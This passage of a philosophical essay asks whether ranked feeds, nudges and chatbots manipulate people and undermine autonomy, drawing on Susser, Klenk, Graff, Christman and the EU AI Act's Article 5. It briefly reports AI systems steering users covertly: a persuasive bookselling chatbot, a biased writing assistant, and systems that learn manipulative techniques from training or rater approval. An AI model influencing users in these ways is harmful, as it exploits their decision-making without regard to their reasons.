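This is a fair objection to anyone who treats a lack of awareness as proof of influence. The experiment on advance directives provides a counterexample. The researchers also asked people about their overall goal for care at the end of life, again with an answer already ticked. Among those who hadn't been told about the defaults, 81.7 per cent chose comfort when it was ticked and 78.2 per cent chose it when prolonging life was ticked. The researchers concluded that the default had made no difference.

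Researchers can detect an influence that people can't feel by comparing randomly assigned groups. In the same experiment, no participant could tell from her own form whether the ticks had changed her answer about feeding tubes, but the difference between the two groups showed the effect. Such a comparison can also produce evidence against the theory, as it did in the half of the X experiment that turned the algorithm off.

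Random assignment can establish that an influence exists, but often not how it works. Audits can help by recording what a system shows to different people and what it leaves out, but they need data that platforms often control. FeedVis, for example, relied on Facebook's interface for outside software, which the company could have shut off. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which should make European researchers less dependent on a company's goodwill.

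A company's aims are harder to observe from outside, and the best evidence usually comes from its own documents. For example, Facebook's internal messages revealed things about targeting insecure teenagers that no study of users could have. But such documents mostly become public through leaks, lawsuits and official inquiries, so they overrepresent companies that someone already suspected.

Debriefing can help show whether people would have chosen differently had they known about the steering. In the bookshop experiment, most people who had kept their book still wanted it after the debriefing. This is some evidence that the chatbot had not overridden their wishes, but it isn't decisive, because the advance directive results suggest that a default can keep affecting people's answers after they learn about it.

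Researchers can test whether an influence is covert by telling people that a feed or a chatbot may be biased, giving them time and a small reward for finding out how, and counting the correct answers. If most people succeeded quickly, the influence would not be covert by Susser and colleagues' definition, even if few had noticed it before.

These methods are much less useful for studying the kind of power Lukes described. Researchers can't randomly assign people to grow up without ranked feeds, and people who avoid them differ from everyone else in other ways. Researchers might instead compare regions or age groups that got a feature at different times, much as Crenson compared Gary with East Chicago. Without such a comparison, the claim that platforms have shaped what a whole generation wants is a plausible guess.

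## Is hidden influence manipulation?

Comparing randomly assigned groups can show that a feed or a default steers people without their noticing, but not whether this is manipulation, because that depends on what manipulation is. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation is always hidden. Other philosophers think people can manipulate one another openly and that plenty of hidden influence is harmless.

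The dispute has practical consequences. If manipulation has to be hidden, a company can stop manipulating people by putting up a notice, even if the notice doesn't change how those people behave.

### The hidden-influence account

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision-making by targeting and exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. They developed this definition by contrasting manipulation with persuasion and coercion.

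Suppose Tom wants to borrow his sister's car. He can persuade her by offering reasons she can weigh for herself, such as a bus strike on the day of his job interview. He can coerce her by threatening to smash the windscreen, which leaves her only one sensible choice. Either way, she knows what he is doing. But he can also mention, as if by chance, how generous their older brother is, because he knows she hates to look mean beside him. If she lends him the car and later realises why he said it, she will probably feel "played", which Susser and colleagues consider the distinctive experience of having been manipulated.

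Tom could also make up the job interview. Susser and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation, in which the manipulator plants a false belief and lets the other person reason from it. But the remark about the brother may be true. Manipulators can also exploit guilt, temptation or jealousy, or biases most people share, such as judging a price against the first figure they heard.

Susser and colleagues compare their account with three older ones, which they take from the philosopher Robert Noggle. Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason, as a subliminal message would. Others define it as pressure that gives a person something to lose by refusing, but not enough to amount to coercion. Still others define it as trickery, and their model manipulator is Shakespeare's Iago, who leads Othello to suspect his wife.

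Three definitions of manipulation each have trouble with some cases. The first is influence that bypasses reason, but *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) points out that people often accept a trusted source's word without deliberating, though nobody is manipulating them. Charm can also manipulate people without seeming to bypass their reason. The second is pressure, but Iago manipulates Othello without ever penalizing him for refusing anything. The third is any influence between persuasion and coercion, which would wrongly include dressing smartly for a job interview.

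Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation is the closest to the trickery view, but it is easier to check. An investigator can ask whether the person could easily have found out what was influencing her, instead of whether something was a trick.

### The cafeteria

A nudge is a change in how options are presented, meant to alter behaviour without removing any option. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who made the idea famous, recommend nudges that help people save for retirement or eat better. Susser and colleagues think some nudges are manipulative, depending on whether they are hidden and whether they exploit or correct a bias. A nutrition label is in plain view and helps people think, so it isn't manipulative. A cafeteria that puts salad at eye level is a likelier case because it relies on a bias and is meant to work without the diner's awareness.

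If the manager put the most profitable dessert there instead, many people would call it manipulation, even though the method is the same. If they are right, placing the salad there is manipulation too, though its better purpose may justify it.

Thaler and Sunstein defend nudging by arguing that a cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level, so the manager can't help influencing diners and might as well do it for their benefit. But the manager can still avoid trying to steer them. Stocking the shelves at random would influence what diners choose without being an attempt to get them to choose anything in particular.

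A better argument against calling the cafeteria manipulative comes from Susser and colleagues' own definition, under which an influence is covert only if people couldn't easily become aware of it by trying. The shelf is in plain view, and a diner who wondered why she had taken the salad might well work it out, though she couldn't tell whether she would otherwise have taken the chips. The definition is unclear about whether she must be able to discover only the layout and its purpose, or also what difference it made. On the first reading, neither the cafeteria nor a bright blue "Accept all" button is manipulative, but on the second, nearly every default that exploits a bias is.

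### Manipulation in plain sight

Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022) that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. He borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing how guilty this will make her feel, and she cancels. She may fully understand what he is doing.

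The philosopher Moti Gorin describes a case in which two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and talks about the pleasures of being drunk, without hiding his aim. At a stressful moment she starts drinking again. Her work suffers, and he gets the promotion.

Klenk adds an online version. A marketing expert who doesn't plan to have children starts seeing adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and why companies do it, but the adverts still make her doubt her decision.

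Susser and colleagues anticipated cases like the open guilt trip. They suspect that the manipulator in such cases has usually tried to hide his strategy and failed, which would make the guilt trip only an attempt at manipulation. Once people know that someone is trying to influence them, they can consider it when deciding what to do, as they do with many other influences every day.

This describes a salesman whose flattery is too obvious to work, but not Gorin's colleague, who hid nothing and got what he wanted. It also assumes that people can correct for an influence once they know about it, and the experiments on disclosure give little support for that. Susser and colleagues could answer that people warned about the bookselling chatbot or the biased writing assistant knew about the influence but not how it worked, so its method was still hidden. That answer wouldn't cover the recovering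 alcoholic, who knew both the aim and the method.

They could instead say that the rival did something wrong that isn't manipulation, such as preying on an illness. That would save the definition but depart from how people use the word, since an open guilt trip is one of the first things many would call manipulative. Klenk cites the philosopher Allen Wood, who finds it "more appalling than reassuring" that advertisers can manipulate people without deceiving them. Defenders of the definition would have to say that Wood has misunderstood the word, which would be odd.

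Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend on the victim. Suppose a car salesman asks two customers to imagine their colleagues' faces when they see the car. Anna doesn't notice the appeal to her pride and buys the car, but Ben sees through it and leaves. By Susser and colleagues' definition, the salesman has manipulated only Anna, even though he did the same thing to both of them. Klenk thinks whether an act is manipulation should depend on what the manipulator does, not on whether the target notices.

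This is less of a problem than Klenk suggests, because other words for influence work the same way. Someone who tells a lie that nobody believes has still lied, but hasn't deceived anyone. Similarly, the salesman behaved manipulatively towards both customers but manipulated only one of them. Klenk himself distinguishes acting manipulatively from succeeding in manipulating someone, though he thinks Susser and colleagues mean to describe the act.

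His practical worry is more serious. If influence stops being manipulation once people are aware of it, governments may find it easier to teach the public to spot tricks than to stop companies from using them. A label would also make the persuasive bookselling chatbot non-manipulative but not much less persuasive.

Critics also point out that much unnoticed influence isn't manipulative. A patient may not notice anything a nurse does to help during an operation, but the nurse isn't manipulating anyone. This example counts against Susser and colleagues' slogan "manipulation is hidden influence" but not against their full definition, because the nurse doesn't exploit any weakness in how the patient makes decisions. Klenk acknowledges in a footnote that defenders of the account claim only that manipulation must be hidden, not that everything hidden is manipulation. Showing that users didn't notice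 how a feed was ranked therefore isn't enough to show that the ranking was manipulative.

### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

Klenk would drop the requirement of secrecy and ask how the manipulator chose the method. On his view, manipulative influence aims to get someone to do, think or feel a particular thing, and the manipulator's choice of method isn't meant to show that person her reasons for doing so. A typical manipulator thinks something like "I want you to do this, and I would have used this method even if it didn't show you why you should."

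The open cases clearly count as manipulation under this definition. Janice's father talks about his fear because guilt works on her, and the rival offers drinks because he wants a relapse. The definition also covers some influence that uses only good arguments. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk describes another of Gorin's examples, a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she expects the arguments to win her the election. Klenk thinks she is acting manipulatively because she cares only about what works, even though her voters may end up better informed.

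On Klenk's account, the cafeteria manager is also a manipulator. He may care a great deal whether diners have good reasons to eat salad, but he chose the shelf because it changes what they take, not because it shows them those reasons. Klenk doesn't mean this as a condemnation. Parents influence small children this way all the time, and he suspects it is often permissible.

A feed that maximises engagement fits this definition very well. Klenk's example is YouTube's system for suggesting the next video. Its function is to keep people watching, and it doesn't check whether an extremist video gives the viewer any reason to watch. X's published formula likewise has no term for whether a post is true or would help the reader think, so a jibe at a politician can score as high as a guide to mending a bicycle.

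But suppose the feed shows a cyclist the guide, with exactly the instructions she needs, because people like her tend to copy the link. By Klenk's test, this influence is manipulative, just as it is with the jibe, although she gets sound advice that she can check for herself. One could reply that people tend to copy links to things they find useful, so a company that gives copied links a high weight may be aiming partly at usefulness. Whether the feed is indifferent would then depend on why the company chose its weights, which outsiders rarely know.

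To get round this, Klenk suggests comparing what a system shows with what it would have shown if it had been designed to reveal reasons. A large gap would suggest indifference. He admits that the idea needs more work, because someone would first have to specify what revealing reasons involves. That is fairly easy to imagine for a feed about an election, but much harder for one that recommends songs.

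The greater difficulty is the definition's breadth. Klenk accepts that many ordinary sales would count as manipulative, and he worries that every generative AI system might, which would make the label useless for telling good uses from bad. Read literally, the definition even includes the nurse, because an anaesthetic makes a patient feel no pain and nobody chooses it for the reasons it reveals. Klenk presumably means to cover only what people do, think or feel for reasons, but he would have to state that restriction.

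A broad definition of manipulation makes it easy to show that feeds manipulate people, but it also makes the rest of the case for manufactured consent harder to argue. If a parent who turns putting on a coat into a game counts as a manipulator, it is much less plausible that manipulation in general takes away autonomy or makes an agreement worthless. Critics who want to claim that it does need a narrower definition, and they may have to supplement Klenk's test with an account of which indifferent influences are wrong.

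### When nobody meant the effect

Klenk's definition suits software better than Susser and colleagues', which requires an intention.

In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) argues that this requirement makes manipulation the wrong concept for much of what feeds do. He imagines a user called Alice, who sees one photograph after another of her friends at parties and becomes dissatisfied with her quiet evenings. An advert for concert tickets then appears, and she buys two. The system had learned that people like her tend to click on such adverts after seeing posts like these.

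In another version of the story, Alice's friend Brandon, rather than an advert, happens to invite her to the concert at that moment, without knowing what mood she is in. She may decide just as poorly, but nobody would say Brandon had manipulated her, because he didn't mean to take advantage of how she felt. So intention seems to matter, and Graff asks whose intention could be behind the feed.

The intention might be the company's. But philosophers dispute whether companies have intentions, and companies manage their public statements too carefully for these to be good evidence. The available evidence also tends to be vague. For example, other philosophers have cited Google's advice to app developers to "consider multiple monetization models", which shows that Google is interested in money but not that it intends to influence people in any particular way. The intention might instead belong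 to individual employees, but each of them may have worked on a small part of the system without foreseeing the result. The claim that an algorithm has intentions is so controversial that Graff thinks no complaint about platforms should rest on it.

His argument works better for particular effects than for a company's general aim. Klenk quotes Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, who said that its creators had knowingly set out to "exploit a vulnerability in human psychology". Parker's wording is close to Susser and colleagues' definition. His remark doesn't show that anyone at Facebook wanted a particular user to feel lonely on a particular evening, but manipulation may not require such a specific intention. A swindler who sends out a thousand different letters still intends to fool people, even without knowing which letter will fool whom.

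Where no such admission exists, several philosophers reply that the influence only has to be non-accidental. In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a 2024 Cardiff University blog post, Klenk argues that YouTube's recommendations qualify because the system's function is to increase engagement, whatever anyone at YouTube intended. Elsewhere he gives the example of software that tests several versions of a web page and automatically keeps the most successful one. The site's owner may never look at that version. If it hides the "cancel" button, the button stays hidden because hiding it made the page more successful, even though nobody decided to obstruct customers.

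Jessica Pepp and three other philosophers make the idea more precise in "Manipulative machines", a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). They propose that an influence counts as manipulation only if the behaviour that produces it occurs partly because it tends to have that influence. In one of their examples, Jane is superstitious about cracks in the pavement and is frightened by a streak of mud that she mistakes for one. The mud doesn't manipulate her, because its tendency to frighten people isn't why it is there. Brandon's invitation isn't manipulation either, since he would have sent it whatever Alice's mood. Alice's feed does meet the condition, since the system put the party photographs before the advert because that order gets clicks.

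Pepp and her co-authors also leave out intention for a practical reason. A regulator who had to prove what people privately intended would often get it wrong, but could usually establish more easily what a system does and why it keeps doing it.

Graff thinks this is a move in the right direction but objects that usually nobody can explain why a neural network produced a particular output. That is true, but the proposal requires only part of the explanation. If engineers train a network to predict clicks and then rank adverts by its predictions, an advert's tendency to attract clicks is part of the reason it appears, even if nobody knows which of Alice's habits the network relied on. Graff prefers to leave open whether to call this manipulation, and to ask instead whether the system puts users' autonomy at risk.

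Pepp and her co-authors' condition applies to each effect separately. If conservative posts rose in X's feed only because they attracted more engagement, the feed may have manipulated people into engaging with them, but the change in people's views would not count as manipulation because it was a by-product. Klenk's definition leads to the same conclusion, since it also depends on what the influence was aimed at.

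The recommender that polarised simulated users is different, because the benefit of shifting their views explains its behaviour. A real platform that worked this way would be manipulating opinions even if everyone who built it objected. On present evidence, however, the case that feeds manipulate people's attention is stronger than the case that they manipulate people's opinions.

### Where the EU's AI Act draws the line

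Philosophers disagree about whether hidden influence is manipulation, but the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI systems since 2 February 2025, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Prohibited practices*. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 added two other prohibited practices but, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, rolled back nothing already in force.

Article 5(1)(a) applies to AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". A regulator must establish that a system uses such a technique, and that the technique has the aim or the effect of "materially distorting" people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The regulator must also establish that the technique leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and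 that this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" to them or to someone else.

The Act doesn't define the three kinds of technique, but the non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give examples. Subliminal techniques include flashing images too briefly for viewers to notice. Manipulative techniques include playing background sounds that make users anxious and sending messages that exploit an individual's personal data. A chatbot uses a deceptive technique if it imitates a relative's voice to defraud someone.

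Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban can cover influence that people notice but still can't control or resist, so secrecy isn't essential. The Commission thus agrees with Klenk about cases where the influence is open. An AI companion that openly tempted a recovering alcoholic to drink could fall under Article 5, if it met the other conditions.

Despite the word "purposefully", the European Commission says that the ban can apply even if nobody intended the effect, as when a system learns manipulative techniques by itself from its training data or because they won approval from the people rating its answers. The Commission excludes incidental manipulative behaviour, as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions against any reasonably likely significant harm. A chatbot that sometimes invents facts will often fall outside the ban for similar reasons. The distinction between learned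 and incidental behaviour resembles the one that Pepp and her co-authors draw between a feed and a streak of mud.

The requirement of significant harm makes the ban much narrower than any of the philosophers' definitions. The Commission also excludes minor influences and lawful persuasion. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, states that common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. Breaking the ban can cost a company €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says regulators should interpret all the Act's prohibitions narrowly, partly because the fines are so large.

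Most of the influence researchers have measured would probably be lawful under Article 5. The persuasive bookselling chatbot changed many decisions, but a reader has not suffered significant harm if she ends up with a $7 novel as good as the one she would otherwise have picked. A small shift in someone's view of Ukraine would be at least as hard to bring under the ban. The ban would much more likely cover a chatbot that talked people with money troubles into payday loans, since the guidelines specifically mention pushing people into seriously harmful financial decisions.

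A practice that falls outside Article 5 can still be illegal. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the GDPR and the Digital Services Act already regulate manipulation that relies on personal data or takes place on online platforms. EU consumer law may suit the bookseller's case better, because it applies when an unfair practice is likely to change what an average consumer buys, even if the purchase does no serious damage. The EU's highest court has also held that even accurate information can be misleading if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision.

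The "average consumer" is a reasonably well-informed and observant person, a standard that fits poorly with a system that adapts to each user. Under Article 5, regulators will usually consider the average member of the group a system targets. But the European Commission allows them to consider a specific individual when the manipulation is closely tailored to that person.

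## Does manipulation take away autonomy?

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and Online Manipulation*, hold that a person can remain fully autonomous even while someone is manipulating her. They therefore reject an inference critics often make, that if a feed or a chatbot manipulates people, those people no longer govern themselves.

Suppose Ruth rents a flat and has no firm opinion on rent control. For six months she reads a ranked feed that often shows her posts by people campaigning for a cap on rents, because users like her tend to reply to them. Nobody at the company cares about rents. By spring she supports a cap. She then reads an article about how the feed works and some of the posts it left out, including objections from economists. She still supports the cap. Is that opinion her own?

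### Competency and authenticity

Philosophers often divide the conditions for autonomy into competency and authenticity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains. Competency requires that a person can think rationally, control herself and avoid systematic self-deception. Authenticity requires that she would, on reflection, endorse the values and desires that move her. A smoker who hates wanting cigarettes may reason well and still act on a desire she rejects.

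Susser and colleagues adopt undemanding versions of both conditions. They count emotions and convictions as part of deliberation, and they don't require a person to examine all her motives, as long as she could in principle do so and would endorse what she found.

They argue that covert influence damages both competency and authenticity. A countdown clock that hurries a shopper, or an advert that appears while she is chatting with friends, makes it harder for her to think about whether she wants the product. She may then pursue a goal she never chose. Hidden influence also stops her from considering whether to endorse what is motivating her, so she may act for reasons that aren't her own.

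A person can suffer one of these harms without the other. Susser and colleagues imagine a psychiatrist whose adverts reach people with suspected depression at the times of day when they probably feel worst. Someone who sees an advert may well want treatment, and be right to seek it, without knowing that the timing helped persuade her.

Susser and colleagues think manipulation harms people even when it helps them reach their own goals, because it harms the way they decide. A well-meaning manipulator who secretly gets a man to exercise and eat better leaves him healthier but "opaque to himself". They compare the man to someone whose lifelong bad habit vanishes overnight, and who is pleased but also confused and suspicious. They also quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even if a decorator would do it better.

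The example of the vanished habit shows that it can be unsettling not to understand one's own behaviour, though few people would want the habit back. Scanlon's furniture example is less relevant, because a decorator who takes over makes the decision for him, while hidden influence interferes with how a person makes her own decision.

On this account, if the feed was manipulating Ruth, it harmed her autonomy over the winter, when she didn't know why she kept reading about rents. But if the harm was that she didn't understand her own reasons, it should mostly have ended once she understood them.

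Harming someone's autonomy is much less than taking it away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates basic autonomy, the minimal status of a responsible person who can speak for herself, from ideal autonomy, which few people, if any, achieve. Most adults must count as having basic autonomy, because legal responsibility, equal political standing and protection from paternalism are all connected with it. If six months on a ranked feed destroyed it, officials would have a reason to make Ruth's decisions for her own good, which hardly any critic of platforms wants. The more plausible complaint is that the feed made her less autonomous about one subject, much as an addicted smoker can lose control of one habit and still be an autonomous person.

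### Klenk and Hancock's objection

Michael Klenk and Jeff Hancock, a communication scholar, set out the case against online technology as an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. Online technologies influence their users.
2. Online technologies are manipulative.
3. If an influence is manipulative, it undermines autonomy.
4. So online technologies undermine autonomy.

They think the evidence supports the first premise, and they mention doubts about the second without pursuing them. They reject the third.

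Their objection depends on the difference between a necessary link and a frequent one. All bachelors are unmarried by definition, but many bottles are plastic and others aren't, so a particular bottle has to be checked. If manipulation often but not always undermines autonomy, then showing that a feed manipulates people isn't enough to show that it undermines their autonomy. Someone also has to investigate how it affected them.

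Klenk and Hancock say that Susser and colleagues believe in a necessary link between manipulation and harm to autonomy. They seem to describe that view correctly, since Susser and colleagues write that manipulation "always carries a harm", and the harm they mean is to autonomy. But part of Klenk and Hancock's evidence is a phrase about people slowing down to reflect, which they treat as part of the definition of manipulation. The phrase comes from a passage explaining why nutrition labels aren't manipulative.

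Klenk and Hancock's counterexample is an imaginary app called Breakthrough. Its creator, Johannes, values autonomy above everything and wants to free people from convention. The app reminds users of their goals, points out where social expectations may have influenced them, and prompts them to reconsider. It draws on their own motives and on what its algorithm classifies as good reasons. One keen user, Cordula, stops seeing several old friends because the friendships now seem merely conventional, and trains for a triathlon instead. She has thought this over and prefers her new life. Klenk and Hancock argue that she is autonomous by the usual tests, since she responds to reasons and endorses her motives. Yet she also seems to them to be manipulated, because the app has an "overpowering and illegitimate influence" on her.

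The app probably hasn't manipulated Cordula at all. It works openly and encourages her to think, so it doesn't meet Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation. It doesn't meet the definition Klenk later defended either. On that definition, a manipulator doesn't choose a method in order to show people their reasons, but Johannes designed the app to do that. Klenk and Hancock are relying on an uneasy feeling about the case, which could have other causes. Cordula may depend too heavily on one adviser, or she may have treated her friends badly.

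Suppose Johannes also has the app hold back messages from old friends until late at night, because he has found that tired users don't answer and gradually lose touch. This is deliberate and covert, and it exploits a weakness, yet Cordula still endorses her new life whenever she thinks about it. Anyone who judges autonomy only by what a person endorses now would have to call her autonomous. Many people would conclude instead that present endorsement isn't enough.

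Klenk and Hancock also have a more general argument that doesn't depend on intuitions about Cordula. If she endorses eating healthily, one can ask what led her to endorse it, whether those grounds are authentically hers, what led her to accept them, and so on without end. Someone could have manipulated her at any step. A theory that required every step to be free of manipulation would count almost no one as autonomous, so they conclude that a reasonable theory must allow some manipulation.

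This regress is a well-known problem for theories based on endorsement, since a person's judgements about her desires can be as distorted as the desires themselves. But the regress alone gives as much reason to doubt that she is autonomous as to think that autonomy is compatible with manipulation. Klenk and Hancock therefore need their further point about not demanding too much for autonomy. That point is persuasive for minor or distant influences, because a doctor's career is still her own even if a teacher once flattered her into studying biology. It is much less persuasive for the delayed messages, which were recent and made a large difference. A theory can presume that people are autonomous and still make exceptions when there is a particular reason to distrust how they came to want something.

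### How a desire came about

The philosopher John Christman's theory makes such exceptions. Christman started from theories about people's attitudes to their own desires and added a condition about how those desires arose (Quante, 2012, *Autonomous by default*). In his 1991 version, as quoted in *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 2020), a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she paid attention to how it was developing and didn't resist, or if she wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention. Christman also required that nothing inhibit her reflection, and that her reflection be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

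Klenk and Hancock discuss Christman but describe his theory only in terms of a person's ability to evaluate and adjust her motives. They leave out its historical part, which matters most here. In their original story, Cordula passes his test easily, because she knew what the app was for and used it eagerly. In the version with delayed messages she probably fails, because she would have objected if she had noticed the delays. Her indifference to her friends would then not be autonomous, however content she is. So a historical account can classify some manipulated endorsements as non-autonomous.

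By Christman's test, a person can be manipulated and still be autonomous. Suppose Cordula finds out about the messages and, after thinking clearly, truthfully says that she would have let Johannes carry on. She is then autonomous in this respect, although Johannes manipulated her. Klenk and Hancock are therefore right that manipulation doesn't necessarily undermine autonomy, at least on a theory like Christman's, though their own example doesn't establish this.

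Christman's test is harder to apply to Ruth because she has changed. In the autumn she might have resisted a company choosing what she read about housing, but by spring she may be glad that it did. In later work, Christman asked whether a person would feel alienated from her desire after sustained reflection on how she really came to have it. This version relies on the judgment of the later Ruth, who doesn't feel that her opinion is foreign to her. But she needs an adequate description of that history to apply the test, and she can learn little about what her own feed did from an article about feeds in general.

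### Selves that other people have shaped

Everyone is influenced by other people. Ruth got her first ideas about fairness from her parents, and a bad landlord probably influenced her views on landlords. Relational accounts of autonomy start from this fact. Some critics of more individualist theories hold that people cannot step back from all their relationships to assess them, because those relationships, and even the language they think in, partly make them who they are. Susser and colleagues also accept that autonomous people are socially situated and learn from society what an independent decision is.

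Relational theorists don't treat all influences as equal, since some circumstances support people's ability to decide and others weaken it. A defender of ranked feeds might say that an algorithm is just one more influence, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks an autonomous person must have made herself from nothing, but it doesn't address this difference. *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, a book chapter, counts supportive social circumstances as part of autonomy, along with competence and authenticity. Its hypothetical example is a person raised in a closed religious community whose leaders restrict information and assign roles by gender. As an adult she may have the money to leave, and nobody would stop her from acting on her wishes, but she has absorbed the community's view of what her options are.

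Ruth's position is very different because she can look up the economists' objections and has colleagues and newspapers outside the feed. The comparison would be closer if everyone she knew used the same feed and cut ties with anyone who disagreed about rents.

Relational accounts that set requirements of this kind are also open to misuse. If a person freely chooses a life in which others make most of her decisions, someone who uses such an account to deny her autonomy may be judging her values instead. In politics, people may be tempted to blame opinions they think are wrong on a bad environment. One check is to ask whether we would judge Ruth's autonomy differently if the same feed had turned her against rent caps.

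### Desires people would rather not have

Brown (2025) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommender systems affect people's capacity to be authentic, whether or not they manipulate anyone. Brown discusses two parts of authenticity. The first, which he calls volitional alignment, is acting on desires one reflectively endorses. A lawyer who took up law to please her parents but really wants to paint lacks it. The second is understanding oneself well enough to know what to endorse.

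He thinks feeds work against volitional alignment by design, because they learn mainly from behaviour. If a user stops at a video for twelve seconds, she may have enjoyed it, hated it, or considered such videos a waste of time, or she may have stopped scrolling because her husband was talking to her. The recorded behaviour is the same in each case, so she is likely to get more of these videos.

There is some evidence that people's online habits conflict with what they want. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who let people set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. Participants weren't paid to set limits, but 78 per cent did and were still using them in the final weeks. Over 12 weeks the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. If manipulation often but not always undermines autonomy, this is the kind of evidence needed to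 show it. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, since a game or a chronological feed might be just as hard to put down.

Klenk and Hancock suggest studying the experiences that make people feel their autonomy is compromised. That would be useful but would miss influences people don't feel. For example, most users of the biased writing assistant denied that it had affected them. A better measure is to record what people want and compare it with what they later do, as with the limits on phone use.

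Brown also assumes that the desires people endorse are the ones that express who they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that reflective judgements are often rationalisations, and cites an argument that acting on a whim can express what someone cares about better than careful self-scrutiny. A man who says he wants to watch documentaries but always picks football may be wrong about what he cares about. Feeds also take some account of people's stated wishes. X's formula, for instance, subtracts points from posts a user is likely to mark "not interested".

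Recommendations can also help people understand themselves. Brown describes a BBC journalist, Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines. But people can easily misread such suggestions. In one of his invented cases, Farah, a progressive Muslim, sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative and starts avoiding her relatives. In fact, the system showed her the posts because of the part of London she lives in. Ruth could make a similar mistake if she took the campaigners' posts as a sign that she was a natural activist, when the system had shown them to her only because she lived among renters.

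Brown recommends that platforms ask users what they want in their feeds and explain why each item appears. He concedes that most people ignore the controls they already have, and that better controls could lead to fewer chance discoveries. House, for example, would probably never have asked for the programmes that made her think.

### Reasons of one's own

Graff would ask what the feed did to Ruth's ability to act for her own reasons, and would set aside whether anyone manipulated her. That ability has two parts, the first of which is responding to facts that actually count in favour of an action. Suppose a man with toothache visits a dentist who, unknown to him, bribed her way through dental school and can't treat him. He has a motive for going but no good reason.

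The second is acting on reasons that fit one's longer-term commitments. Alice, who bought concert tickets after her feed had made her dissatisfied with her quiet evenings, might have planned to spend those evenings learning French. One concert hardly matters, but if the feed exploits the same mood night after night, her evenings will no longer follow any plan of hers, even though she had some reason for each outing. Explaining the advert to her would solve only part of the problem, because she might agree that she wants livelier evenings and still never learn French.

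Graff considers an influence wrongful, other things being equal, if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could avoid it. He compares this to exposing people to asbestos, which is wrong even if nobody can prove that it caused a particular person's cancer. His standard doesn't require reconstructing how each user made up her mind.

The case against feeds lacks the kind of evidence that exists for asbestos, which is known to be dangerous because researchers have compared people exposed to it with people who weren't. Graff argues that ranking systems detect moods with unusual precision and exploit them without restraint, but he offers his examples mostly as illustrations and calls the research on social media and self-esteem somewhat inconclusive. Experiments on tailored political messages have often found that personal data adds little. But those experiments mainly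 matched messages to people's lasting characteristics, whereas Alice's case depends on catching her in a passing mood.

Ruth does well by Graff's standards if the posts that convinced her were accurate and she already cared whether people could afford to stay in her neighbourhood, but badly if the posts used invented figures. In either case, the company may have taken an unjustified risk with its users, just as a driver who runs a red light does something wrong even if nobody is crossing.

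### Can a nudge give someone a reason?

All these worries are weaker if steering often works through people's reasoning. The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* that well-designed nudges do work this way, and that both sides of the debate have wrongly assumed that nudges bypass reasoning. A default, for example, can serve as an implicit recommendation, and following recommendations is often sensible.

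Levy discusses a study in which lung specialists read about a patient's symptoms, and 54 per cent ordered a scan. Others learned that a doctor had already ordered the scan but nobody had performed it yet, and only 29 per cent cancelled it. The researchers called this difference a bias because the symptoms were the same. Levy replies that a colleague's decision is itself evidence about what the patient needs. He extends the argument to voters who favour the first name on a ballot. The order comes from the alphabet or a lottery, so it gives no information about the candidates, but the voters may be applying a habit that is sensible in other settings.

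He is convincing about the doctors but less so about defaults in general, because they can work even when they carry no recommendation. In the experiment on end-of-life care, the default still shifted the answers of people who knew that other participants had the opposite default. *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings* describes a related objection, that nudges rely on features people don't regard as meaningful to their decision, such as which item is closest.

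Even when a nudge gives people a reason, the reason may be bad. Levy says a badly chosen default undermines autonomy the way a lie does. If a bright "Accept all" button is a recommendation, it comes from a company that profits when people follow it. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, agrees that people can reason well while being nudged, but points out that designers can rely on that reasoning to lead people towards the designers' ends.

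On Levy's view, too, whether steering undermines autonomy depends on the case. The philosopher Geoff Keeling argued that nudges designed to make people more receptive to evidence don't respect autonomy. Levy (2017) replied in *Nudges to reason* that Keeling had shown at most that such nudges may threaten autonomy when used in certain ways. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* reports that most scholars accept nudges only under certain conditions. The three main conditions are that the nudge is easy to resist, transparent and rational. A banner that hides the reject button two pages away fails at least the first condition.

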